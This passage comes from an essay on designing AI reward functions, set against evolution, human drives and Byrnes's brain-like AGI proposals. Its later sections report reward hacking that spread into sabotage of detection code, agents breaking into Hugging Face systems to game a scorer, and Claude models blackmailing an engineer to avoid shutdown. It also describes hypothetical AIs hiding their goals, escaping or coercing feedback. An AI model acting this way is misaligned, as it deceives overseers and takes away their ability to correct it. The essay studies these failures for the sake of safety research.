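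The Explorer fixed this by rewarding stillness only near the goal. It also added a reward for upward movement with no matching penalty for downward movement, so an agent could in principle collect reward by moving the pot up and down, much like the simulated bicycle that rode in circles. The Guardian then capped the reward for upward movement so that holding the pot at the goal gave more reward. A reviewer who knew what to look for could have found both problems in the code.

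But even a very simple reward can mislead experts. The rewards in Booth and colleagues' study consisted of four numbers, and 53% of the participants submitted a set that did not encode the task in every layout. One participant chose these:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable, with the highest for being neither hungry nor thirsty and the lowest for being both. An agent that stays at the water gets a reward of 0.3 at nearly every step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of getting there before it is thirsty again, and then it has to walk back with a reward of −1 per step. Most participants had judged how good each situation was without adding up the rewards over time.

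The opposite error is possible too, because a reward that looks wrong can work. Another of DERL's early formulas was

g₁(g₂ + 2g₃/3) + g₄ − 4(g₂ − 1) − 2.

An agent that completes the task with perfect step scores gets a reward of 0.67. One that fails, with the lowest scores at the start and perfect ones at the end, gets at least 3. A reviewer would be right to reject this formula, but agents trained on it completed 89.5% of the validation tasks. Perhaps they never discovered the higher-scoring behaviour, in which case a better learner might. A reviewer can find the incentive by reading the code, but can't tell whether a given agent will discover it without training that agent.

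*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) therefore adds a diagnostic procedure that flags common faults while a language model refines a reward. Rubrics are written in plain English but are harder to check this way. The reward depends on how the judge interprets each criterion, which the rubric does not show, and a method that revises its criteria throughout training can produce more versions than anyone has time to read.

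## Natural selection and human drives

Biologists have to infer an animal's innate values from what it approaches, avoids and learns, whereas a person can read a reward program before any agent trains on it. Natural selection is still the largest known search over reward functions, since it has run for hundreds of millions of years and has produced learners as capable as people. AI researchers also argue about it more than any other case, because people evolved to enjoy sex because it led to offspring, but they often use contraception.

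### Cues that no longer track fitness

Animals choose nest sites and food using cues, such as colour or smell, that were associated with good outcomes in their ancestors' environment. When people change that environment quickly, the same cues can lead to a worse outcome. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) calls this an evolutionary trap, or an ecological trap if the animal is choosing where to live. In the most severe cases, animals prefer the option that gives them the lowest fitness (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019).

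Mayflies lay their eggs in water, but they also try to lay them on solar panels. They recognise water by its reflected light, which is partly polarised, meaning that its waves vibrate mostly in one plane. In *Reducing the Maladaptive Attractiveness of Solar Panels to Polarotactic Insects*, Horváth, Blahó and colleagues (2010) found that light reflected from the panels was almost 100% polarised, compared with 30% to 70% for water. In field tests, mayflies and several other insects tried to lay eggs on the panels more often than on less polarising surfaces, including water. Panels with white lines between the cells attracted 10 to 26 times fewer insects, which is good evidence that polarisation was the cue. Eggs laid on a dry panel die, but the tests did not measure whether any insect population shrank as a result.

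*Lethal Trap Created by Adaptive Evolutionary Response to an Exotic Resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) describes how a native butterfly population died out in an isolated Nevada meadow. Cattle ranching had brought a European plantain to the meadow, and the butterflies began to lay eggs on it. Caterpillars survived better on the plantain than on their traditional plant, so selection favoured females that preferred it, until the whole population depended on it. In 2005, the ranchers removed their cattle. Grass grew up around the plantain and cooled the caterpillars, which need warmth, and the butterflies disappeared. The traditional plant still grew in drier spots that the grass had not affected, but the butterflies no longer used it. New butterflies that preferred the traditional plant arrived in 2013 and 2014.

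The butterflies' preference was beneficial while the cattle stayed. The ranchers' plans could not influence selection, which made the preference universal and so removed the variation that could have saved the population. But this was a single meadow, and a less isolated population might have recovered sooner.

In both examples, the insects probably choose by instinct, so they are more like the berry-eater that always turns left than the one that learns from an innate liking for sweetness. *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) discusses both learning and evolution as ways for native species to adapt. As with the berry-eater's fruits, learning can correct a mistake only if the bad outcome is itself unpleasant. It can't help a mayfly, which dies without finding out what happened to its eggs.

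### Appetite and contraception

Human appetite is closer to an evolved reward function, because people learn what to eat and where to get it. The usual explanation of obesity is that a strong liking for energy-rich food helped ancestors who often went hungry, but now leads people with plenty of food to eat too much. The World Health Organization estimates that 890 million adults, about one in six, were obese in 2022.

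Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of modern food directly in *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain*. Twenty adults living in a hospital ward spent two weeks on ultra-processed food and two on unprocessed food, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. The meals served on both diets contained the same amounts of energy, sugar, fat and fibre. People ate about 500 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while on the unprocessed diet they lost 0.9 kg.

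The trial shows that a change in food can override the body's control of appetite within days, but it doesn't show that a stronger reward was the cause. The participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, so they may have eaten more before they felt full. Overeating also doesn't necessarily lower fitness, because much of the harm from obesity comes after people have had their children. Selection against it is weak by then, as it was for the old creatures that starved in trees in Ackley and Littman's simulation.

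Contraception directly affects how many children people have. Sexual pleasure rewards an act that used to lead to children, but people can now have that pleasure without conceiving. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the average woman now has about 2.3 children, compared with about five in the 1960s. In more than half of all countries, the figure is below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself.

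Contraception only partly explains why people have fewer children. French families began to shrink in the eighteenth century, long before the pill. Parents also need fewer children when they expect them to survive. A small family could even increase fitness if its children did well enough to leave more descendants later. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this with records of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. People with fewer children had richer and better-educated descendants, but not more of them. At least in Sweden, small families promoted things people value, such as security and status, but reduced fitness.

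### Why people get used to what they have

People also quickly get used to improvements in their lives and compare what they have with what they want. Both habits make people less happy, which raises the question of why selection would favour them. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for an answer with the optimal reward framework of Singh and colleagues. They gave simulated agents this reward function:

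f = w₁ r + w₂ (r − Q(s, a)) + w₃ (r − ρ).

- r is the reward from the task itself, such as +1 for food. It takes the place of fitness.
- Q(s, a) is what the agent has learned to expect from action a in situation s. Subtracting it produces habituation, because a familiar reward counts for less.
- ρ is an aspiration level, a fixed standard against which the agent compares each reward.
- w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights between 0 and 1.

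The agents used Q-learning, with all expectations starting at zero. They moved around a 7 by 7 grid with walls, one food location, patches of poison worth −1, and sinkholes that were hard to leave. The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of weights with a range of aspiration levels, and scored each by its average task reward over 100 versions of the grid. The table gives that score for the best agent of each kind.

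| World | Steps in a life | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can stay at the food | 2,500 | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| The agent moves to a random place after each meal | 12,500 | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| The food moves every 1,250 steps | 5,000 | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it made agents explore, much as the small penalty for hunger did in the boxes experiment. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty square gives a reward of −0.95, so the agent soon prefers squares it hasn't visited. An agent with only the task reward values visited and unvisited squares equally, so it wanders at random until it finds the food.

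Habituation helped most when the food moved. Suppose an agent stays at the food and collects +1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of that square approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Once the food has gone, the reward there is zero, but the value falls by at most 1% per step, so the agent waits there for a long time. An agent that compares gets a reward of only 0.05 at the food, and the value approaches 5. If the agent also habituates, the value approaches about 1.04, and when the food disappears, it gets a reward of about −2 and soon leaves.

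A fixed aspiration level changes how an agent learns but not which behaviour is best for it in the long run. In these grids, subtracting the aspiration level ρ from every reward leads to the same choices as leaving the rewards unchanged and starting every expectation at ρ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This equivalence follows from the update rule and holds at exactly that starting value, although Dubey and colleagues report that comparing rewards with an aspiration level can't be reduced to starting with higher expectations.

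Habituation changes what the agent pursues. Once its expectations settle, they match those of an agent with a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂). Even a weight of 0.1 lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.90, which makes the agent much more short-sighted. It would choose one unit of food two steps away over two units twelve steps away, while an agent without habituation would choose the larger meal. The grids had only one food location, so the experiments could not reveal this drawback.

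Comparison could also cause problems late in life. On a larger grid, where food was harder to reach, some agents that had learned to find it began to avoid it. Each meal sent them back to the start, where every visit brought a negative reward, so the value of the start kept falling. One agent standing next to the food learned to take three steps to reach it instead of one. Adding habituation prevented this, because a neutral result raises the reward of an agent that expected a bad one. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through life also helped.

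In further experiments, agents repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain payoffs. When the options were nearly equal, agents that compared earned no more than the others but got lower rewards from their own reward function. When the payoffs drifted constantly, the best agents had an aspiration level that rose at every step. They earned 34,609 over 5,000 choices, or about 7 per choice, compared with 32,220 for agents with only the task reward. But their aspiration level rose from 1.5 to 26.5, so they became less and less satisfied as they succeeded.

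"Satisfied" here means only that the agent's own reward is high. The researchers use this reward as a simple stand-in for happiness and acknowledge that it blurs the difference between liking and wanting. They also suggest that habituation and rising aspirations help explain why people consume too much, but none of their agents could overconsume, because eating never used up the food supply. The simulations give a plausible reason why selection might favour dissatisfaction, but they don't show that it did so in people.

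### What human evolution implies for AI

Hubinger and colleagues used human evolution to illustrate inner misalignment and explained why selection for one objective might often produce an agent that pursues another. A baby that cared only about spreading its genes would need to work out how a stubbed toe affects its chances of having children. Selection can far more easily produce a baby that dislikes pain, because it needs no such reasoning. The two babies behave alike until people invent ways to gain comfort that don't help them reproduce.

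Training could likewise produce an AI system with convenient substitutes for what its developers want, and the difference might show only once the system was capable enough to act on it. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls one version of this a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope think this comparison matches the wrong things. In *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022), Turner argues, much as Byrnes does with the hidden spider, that genes cannot directly specify values about things a person has to learn to recognise. For nearly all of human history nobody had the concept of genetic fitness, so no innate reward could have referred to it. Evolution could set only crude rewards and rules for learning, and each person's values then developed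 from experience. Training a neural network, by contrast, changes the network that acts, and developers can reward or correct the behaviour they care about as soon as they see it.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that every person learns from scratch, so modern people are not a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. People who grew up on the savannah and people who grow up in cities are separate training runs with different data. They turn out differently, as an AI developer would expect of two networks trained on different data.

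Pope also attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to culture. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, and in most species that learning is lost when the animal dies. Culture let people pass some of it on. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. To repeat this, a developer would have to build a learner whose own objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer search, and let it run unsupervised. Pope considers this absurd as engineering, let alone as a safety plan.

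*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope demands too much of an analogy, since ignoring every historical case whose mechanism we understood and which didn't apply directly to AI would rule out most arguments from history. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of his account of evolutionary history misleading. Songbirds, for instance, learn songs from older birds, so animals were passing on what they learned long before there were people. If culture alone were enough to explain humans' rapid progress, other species should have progressed rapidly too.

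Pope's point about separate training runs is a strong argument against the claim that an already trained network will suddenly change its goals, but a much weaker defence of searching for reward functions. Such a search is meant to produce an innate reward that new agents can learn from in environments that were not part of the search. When people who grow up in cities learn from the old rewards and have fewer children, the reward function has failed at this task. Human evolution is therefore a close comparison for the rewards that Zheng and colleagues trained across many lifetimes, whatever it implies about language models.

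Others accept the analogy but draw a more hopeful conclusion. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that evolution selected for traits such as an interest in sex and food, which people still have, and never for caring about fitness itself. If AI training resembles evolution, an AI should be quite likely to keep doing what its training selected for. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* similarly points out that developers train networks for very specific tasks all the time. This is reassuring if training selected for the right thing. But a drive can persist unchanged while its consequences change, as happened with the butterflies' taste for plantain and people's interest in sex.

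Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) argues that evolution succeeded in giving humans drives that lead them to reproduce. There are more than 10,000 times as many humans as members of a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to break the link between drives and reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that lost interest in having young, but we find none. Cannell thinks it doesn't matter that people rarely think about fitness, because evolution gave them many overlapping drives. Some people consciously want a large family or a long bloodline, and if the other drives failed, the genes behind that wish would spread.

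The main reply in the comments on Cannell's essay is that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. One commenter imagines a gene whose carriers have slightly more offspring than their neighbours, although each copy of the gene lowers everyone's number of offspring. In an invented example, couples average 2.2 surviving children when nobody has the gene and 1.8 when everybody does, and carriers always have 5% more than non-carriers. The gene spreads to everyone, and the population then shrinks by a tenth each generation. By this standard, people who could raise more children and choose not to are failing to do what selection favours, however many people there are.

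Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species, so a population with too many genes of this kind loses out to others. Cannell also argues that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. The critics respond that selection within a species is far stronger. They add that if we define the target of evolution as whatever it produced, no outcome could count as misaligned.

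Cannell is right that misspecified drives need not lead to extinction, and that their carriers can do very well for a long time. But the evidence is limited. It comes from one species, and as Cannell acknowledges, we would not be here to discuss it if our own lineage had died out. Reliable contraception has also been widespread for only two or three generations. Communities with more children may become a larger share of the population, as another commenter predicts, but this could take a long time. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, a fearful lineage of prey took roughly 150 generations to overtake a sociable one, which would be about 4,000 years in people.

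An AI developer would also judge success differently. Suppose a company trains an agent to look after patients, but the agent cares only about a number on a chart. The patients may do well for years, which would count as success by Cannell's measure. The company would still want to know what the agent was pursuing before giving it control of the chart.

### Goals that training has given AI systems

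Since Pope and Cannell wrote in 2023, researchers have gathered direct evidence about what AI systems learn to pursue. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that learned reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave the model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on exploitable programming tasks from the company's real training.

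At about the time the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. This supports Hubinger and colleagues' general claim, because training that rewarded passing tests also produced a readiness to sabotage. If reward is the objective, the cheating was outer misalignment, since the reward function scored it highly, and the sabotage was inner misalignment, since the reward function never scored it.

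Another result from the same study fits Turner and Pope better. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The same actions with the same rewards led to different values, depending on what the model took the actions to mean. Evolution cannot attach such an explanation to a reward. The researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, so the study shows what can happen rather than how often it does.

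A less controlled example comes from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of cybersecurity skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' written reasoning. The agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway.

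These agents reasoned at great length about the measure used to judge them, whereas people seldom think about reproductive success, the measure that matters in natural selection. The agents therefore do not closely resemble a trained agent that pursues old substitutes and ignores the real measure. This is not good news for developers, because a score is itself only a substitute for what developers want.

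The incident is weak evidence for either side of the dispute about evolution. The agents were told in their instructions that they would fail if they used any method other than the intended one, so some of their interest in scoring may have come from the task rather than from training. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced the behaviour. They also used an AI model to read most of the transcripts and found that it made mistakes.

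*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why, in fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether the rewards in training had encouraged this, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary conversations. When the model had to act on its own with tools, it fell back on habits from its earlier training on human writing, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. One clue was that the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

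They then compared ways to correct the behaviour, measuring how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of scenario:

| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 1% |

A different set of examples, in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, did as well as the last row with about 1/28 as much text. It also did better on a broader test of behaviour, although it resembled the scenarios much less.

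These results are the best support for Turner and Pope's claim that developers have tools that evolution lacked. Natural selection can't teach an animal the reasons for having offspring, but developers can train a model on reasons, and this carried over to new situations better than training on actions did. The second row of the table supports the other side, because training on thousands of examples of the right behaviour in nearly the same situation removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. A model's behaviour in training therefore doesn't determine how it will behave in other situations, even slightly different ones.

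The study provides little evidence about misspecified rewards, since most of its experiments trained the model on examples and documents rather than by reward. When the researchers added a later stage of reinforcement learning, the improvements lasted, but they had chosen tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating, and they say that developers still need a way to make rewards consistent with the values they want.

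## Proposals to design innate drives for AI

Some researchers hope to find such rewards by studying the human brain, since people's innate drives lead at least some of them to be kind and honest. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has developed this idea furthest. He expects that someone will eventually build what he calls brain-like AGI, an AI that learns and plans much as the brain does. Its programmers would have to write its reward function. Byrnes wants to know which one would make the AI care whether people live or die, and he says that neither he nor anyone else has the answer.

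Byrnes doesn't expect language models to become AGI of this kind, because they get most of their abilities by imitating human writing. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he argues that they are far from being able to found a company and run it for years without help. He wrote that in January, and language models have become much more capable since. Adam Marblestone, who supports Byrnes's programme, accepts that it will contribute little to AI safety if language models turn out to be enough for AGI.

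### The part that learns and the part that rewards

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), Byrnes describes the brain as two connected systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Its outputs start out useless and improve with experience, like those of a new neural network. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, runs genetically specified reflexes such as goosebumps and sends the rewards that train the rest of the brain. In this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status because similar learning machinery receives different rewards.

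His main evidence is that the brain processes sensory input twice. A mouse runs for cover when a dark shape grows in the upper part of its view, which often means a bird is diving at it. As with the hidden spider, the genome can't refer to anything the visual cortex will learn, so a separate visual area, the superior colliculus, uses a crude built-in detector. Taste and smell also have two pathways in mammals, and smell has two in fruit flies.

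Byrnes also notes that the telencephalon, which consists mostly of learning regions, makes up 87% of the human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's, 51% of a chicken's and 22% of a frog's. This suggests that flexible behaviour needs a large learning system, but such a system could still have some inborn knowledge.

More controversially, Byrnes thinks that all human motives come directly or indirectly from the Steering Subsystem, including the desire for justice. He points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and sociability. He also argues that intelligence does not make someone kind, since some people without the usual social drives can understand ethics and carry out elaborate plans but don't care about doing right.

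This leaves the question of how fixed circuits can reward things they can't recognise. In an Asterisk essay, Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, but no gene could contain a detector for admired scientists. Byrnes proposes learned circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict one response of the Steering Subsystem, such as crying or fleeing, from what the animal perceives or thinks. Learning preserves the connections that help with the prediction and weakens the others. Eventually a thought can trigger an innate response without the sight or sound that originally caused it.

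Marblestone finds something similar in songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and as it practises, its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Its reward therefore depends on what it has learned and on its situation.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) adds evidence from recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes they use. The learning regions contain many copies of a fairly small set of cell types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem have far more distinct types. Chen and Macosko compare these steering regions to tax software, which needs a separate rule for every special case. They also cite experiments in which stimulating particular cells made rodents feel thirst, itch or nausea, and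 human medical cases in which stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus caused sudden despair, shame or extreme generosity.

The stimulation results are more direct evidence than the variety of cell types, because they link specific places in the brain to specific feelings. The variety of cell types might instead exist because the brainstem also controls breathing and swallowing, which would need specialised circuits even if the brainstem sent no rewards. The three accounts are not independent, since Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with the idea of the two subsystems, thank him for help with the writing, and thank Marblestone for his comments.

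Many neuroscientists and psychologists reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes lists most evolutionary psychologists among them, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that evolution built specialised mental abilities into the brain. Others compare evolution to the first stage of training a neural network and think that a newborn's cortex already has useful habits. Some computational neuroscientists, such as Randall O'Reilly, agree with Byrnes that the cortex learns from scratch. Marblestone thinks that the details of the theory are far from validated and that testing it would take very large brain-mapping projects.

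The dispute matters for AI because Byrnes wants to borrow from the human reward function without copying the rest of the brain. If the cortex contains inborn knowledge about people, an AI with only those rewards might not develop the same feelings.

### Why Byrnes wants a field of reward function design

Byrnes says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and is otherwise about how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the brain learns from rewards but rarely what it rewards. He therefore wants reward function design to become its own field. It would include existing ideas such as curiosity rewards and reward shaping, but he thinks it needs dozens more.

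An obvious reward function can teach an AI something its developer didn't intend. A developer might penalise an AI for lying and stealing, but the program can apply the penalty only when it detects them. Because the AI is in effect penalised for being caught, Byrnes expects a capable one to learn to avoid detection.

His *Reward Function Design*, which he calls a "starter pack", collects five distinctions for people who want to work on the problem:

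- Rewards can depend on behaviour or on thoughts. Nearly all reward functions in AI look only at what an agent does or at the state of the world. Byrnes calls these "behaviorist" and thinks that human guilt and compassion work differently, because a thought alone can set them off.
- Misalignment can be outer or inner, in Byrnes's sense of these terms.
- Desires can concern future outcomes or present conduct. An AI that wants people to end up in control could take over now and hand back power much later. One that wants people to remain in control could not.
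- An agent can generalise before or after it receives the reward. If an animal gets a penalty only when it sees a spider, it can shut its eyes and feel better, and it will learn that hidden spiders are harmless. If a learned predictor helps to produce the penalty, the thought of a hidden spider can be unpleasant too.
- Learning can shape desires too much or too little. With unlimited learning, an agent's desires come to fit the mistakes in its reward function. If the learning stops early, the desires may stay crude or become outdated.

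### From noticing faces to feeling proud

Byrnes combines these ideas in his account of what he calls Approval Reward, the pleasure of other people's good opinion. A child might acquire it as follows:

1. Inborn detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and human touch, and direct the child's attention to people.
2. A Thought Assessor learns to predict these responses from the child's other perceptions and thoughts. It learns only while the detectors indicate that a person is present.
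3. When the child thinks about an absent friend, the predictor still responds. Because it isn't learning at that moment, the friend's absence doesn't teach it to stop.
4. The child notices that the friend is pleased with her and gets a reward.
5. She discovers that merely imagining the friend's approval brings a weaker reward, and she starts to do this often. Byrnes guesses that some people do it 10,000 times a day.
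6. She comes to enjoy being the kind of person her friend would admire, even when she is alone. Byrnes identifies this feeling with pride.

The third step distinguishes this drive from an ordinary reward for being praised. If the predictor kept updating in the friend's absence, it would learn that nobody was there, and the imagined approval would lose its effect.

What people take pride in depends on whom they admire and what those people value, so pride does not have to be moral. In one of Byrnes's examples, a man whose friends like baggy jeans feels proud when he wears them, and also when he mocks a stranger in skinny jeans.

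A related drive, Sympathy Reward, makes it pleasant to think that someone is happy and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Byrnes imagines that a supernatural being offers to buy his wife a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of their deaths would be painful. An AI penalized only for being caught would not have this reason to refuse.

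This chain of steps is a hypothesis. Experiments support parts of it, such as newborns' attention to faces, but Byrnes calls the whole account a sketch and wants much more data on how the relevant brain circuits connect.

### Social drives for an AI

In 2026, Byrnes described what it would take to give an AI versions of these two drives. The AI would need concepts of human emotions, labelled so that the reward function could find them. It would have to apply these concepts when it dealt with people, which ordinary face and speech recognition software could encourage, and the reward function would then have to respond to them. The first requirement is the hardest. In the apple-picking games where concern for others evolved, the program gave each agent the others' scores, but no such number exists for human feelings. Byrnes leans towards searching the AI's network for the relevant concepts,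 although the network would keep changing as the AI learned.

He would leave out spite and the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering. He also thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that wanted people to feel as much pleasure as possible might strap them to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the AI proud of respecting people's wishes.

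Byrnes sees two ways to influence what an AI takes pride in. The AI could copy the values of people whose approval it seeks, but then it might learn to look honest, which is easier than being honest. He prefers to start from something the AI enjoys for its own sake. A person who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers and become proud of knowing about wine. Similarly, an AI that disliked being confused might come to admire clear thinking and take pride in explaining things truthfully.

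He would use such an AI as an adviser that works out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tells people its conclusions, even unwelcome ones. This is currently his favourite plan, though he adds, "I hate it and expect it to fail". He worries that people would ignore the advice. He also worries that an AI that cared too much about the future would escape and act on its own, while one that cared too little would not work on the right problems.

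Byrnes also has doubts about the drives themselves. The AI might feel nothing for people, as most people feel nothing for bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Sympathy has to be strong enough to matter but not so strong that it overrides everything else, and Byrnes doesn't know where that range lies. He expects that finding it would take experiments, since people in whom almost any human drive is extremely strong or weak have serious problems.

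### Would the drives survive without human limits?

A drive that keeps people honest may work only because they can be caught. Byrnes argues both for and against this claim. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being found out and feeling ashamed. A much more capable AI could think of lies that nobody would discover, so this fear would not restrain it. If it wanted admiration, it might even alter people's brains so that they could admire it more.

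Byrnes notices that he fears being caught even in lies that nobody would mind, yet he readily annoys people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he cares more about being honest and correct than about how other people react. People also try to live up to the example of Jesus or a cartoon character. This desire gives them no reason to gain power, since they can't brainwash such a figure into liking them.

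Introspection by one unusually scrupulous person is weak evidence about what would happen in an AI. Byrnes also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. But Lee's power was not absolute, as Byrnes acknowledges, and an AI that could control everyone around it would be in a position no human has ever been in. Byrnes concludes that some forms of pride could survive such an imbalance of power, but only with the right setup.

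Human drives also develop in a human body and culture, at human speed. Developers could try to give an AI a good childhood, with careful supervision and kind company. Byrnes expects the effects to fade if the AI keeps learning, much as children who move to a distant city often drop habits their parents taught them. He thinks its long-term behaviour would depend on its reward function and on the real world, which developers can't control.

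### The drives that developers are likely to choose

Even a sound design for human-like drives would help only if developers used it, and Byrnes doubts that they will. He divides possible drives into three groups. The first group contains drives that an AI probably needs to become intelligent, such as curiosity. The second contains drives that people have but an intelligent AI could do without, such as compassion and guilt. The third contains every drive that no animal has ever had, such as a drive to increase the balance of a particular bank account.

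Byrnes expects developers to combine the first group with the third. If a company wants an AI to make money, a reward based on its bank balance is easy to write and would work well while the AI was weak. A more capable AI might raise the balance by borrowing money or hacking into the bank's website. Compassion is much harder to program, and developers can produce impressive results without it, so he expects them to postpone it until the AI is running. He also says most groups working towards brain-like AI either dismiss the risk of human extinction or think it has an easy solution.

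Developers normally deal with a bad reward by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes agrees that this works today. But an AI good enough at planning would expect to be switched off if it revealed what it wanted, so it might hide its intentions until the developers could no longer stop it.

In a 2025 essay on what they call the "Era of Experience", the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a more flexible approach. The system would adapt its reward in response to feedback from users, so developers would not have to fix it in advance. In principle, users could then correct a reward that had begun to cause harm.

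Byrnes objects that adjusting a reward function helps only if at least one of the available settings leads to an AI that people would want. Nobody has found a family of reward functions known to include such a setting, and he thinks that finding one requires theoretical progress. Feedback could then help set the strength of each drive. He also warns that when human feedback is part of the reward, a capable AI could force people to give positive feedback, for example by kidnapping their families.

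### Many drives or one

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that the way genes steer animals' brains can suggest ideas to AI engineers, even if comparing AI training with evolution has limits. Genes are slow and can't perceive anything, yet they build brains that mostly help them spread. Miller thinks people will be in a similar position when they build AI far more intelligent than themselves.

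Animals have separate drives for food, safety, mates and the care of their young, and these often conflict, as when a gazelle wants to eat fresh shoots near a lion. Miller argues that an animal with a single drive for fitness would learn too slowly. The effects of choosing a bad mate may not appear until the offspring grow up, and many invertebrates die before they see their young. A single drive would also be easier for other animals to exploit, and for the animal itself to satisfy by a shortcut.

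He therefore doubts that one master reward function could make an AI safe. He suggests dividing safety into separate problems and solving each one differently. Examples include preventing cyberattacks on people, sharing energy and computing power fairly, and making a household robot take good care of children. Chen and Macosko similarly note that developers of current language models train the model first and then adjust it with a reward based on people's preferences, whereas evolution built an elaborate system of opposing drives.

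Byrnes agrees that the human reward function is complicated. His rough guess is that describing the hypothalamus in simplified code would take a few thousand lines. But an animal with several drives can still do only one thing at a time, so its brain has to weigh the drives against each other. A capable learner can exploit how the drives are weighed.

Suppose an AI's reward is the sum of an approval score and an honesty score, and that an honest answer gets 1 on each while a manipulative answer gets 50 for approval and 0 for honesty. The manipulative answer has the higher total, 50 to 2, so adding the honesty score doesn't protect against manipulation. If each score is capped at 1, much as hunger fades after a meal, the manipulative answer totals only 1 and the honest answer still totals 2. But the cap works only if the method of scoring honesty detects manipulation when it occurs.

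One commenter on Byrnes's work proposes a limit on everything that an AI wants, following an idea of William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. The AI would value resources by the formula

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the amount it has and α sets how cautious it is. Suppose w is in dollars and α is 0.01. A certain payment of $500 is then worth 0.993 to the AI. An attempt to take over the world with a 99% chance of success is worth at most 0.99, however much the AI would gain, so it prefers the payment. Byrnes replies that such offers work only while people control what the AI can get. Once it can act freely in the world, it can take what it wants with no risk, and the payment no longer matters to it.

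Miller also emphasises how many failures evolution needed. By his account, quadrillions of animals learned the wrong things from bad rewards, and the species alive today are the few that did not die out. People can't safely fail that often with powerful AI. Byrnes does not think these failures show the problem is hard, because evolution also solves easy problems by trial and error.

### Testing altruistic agents in closed simulations

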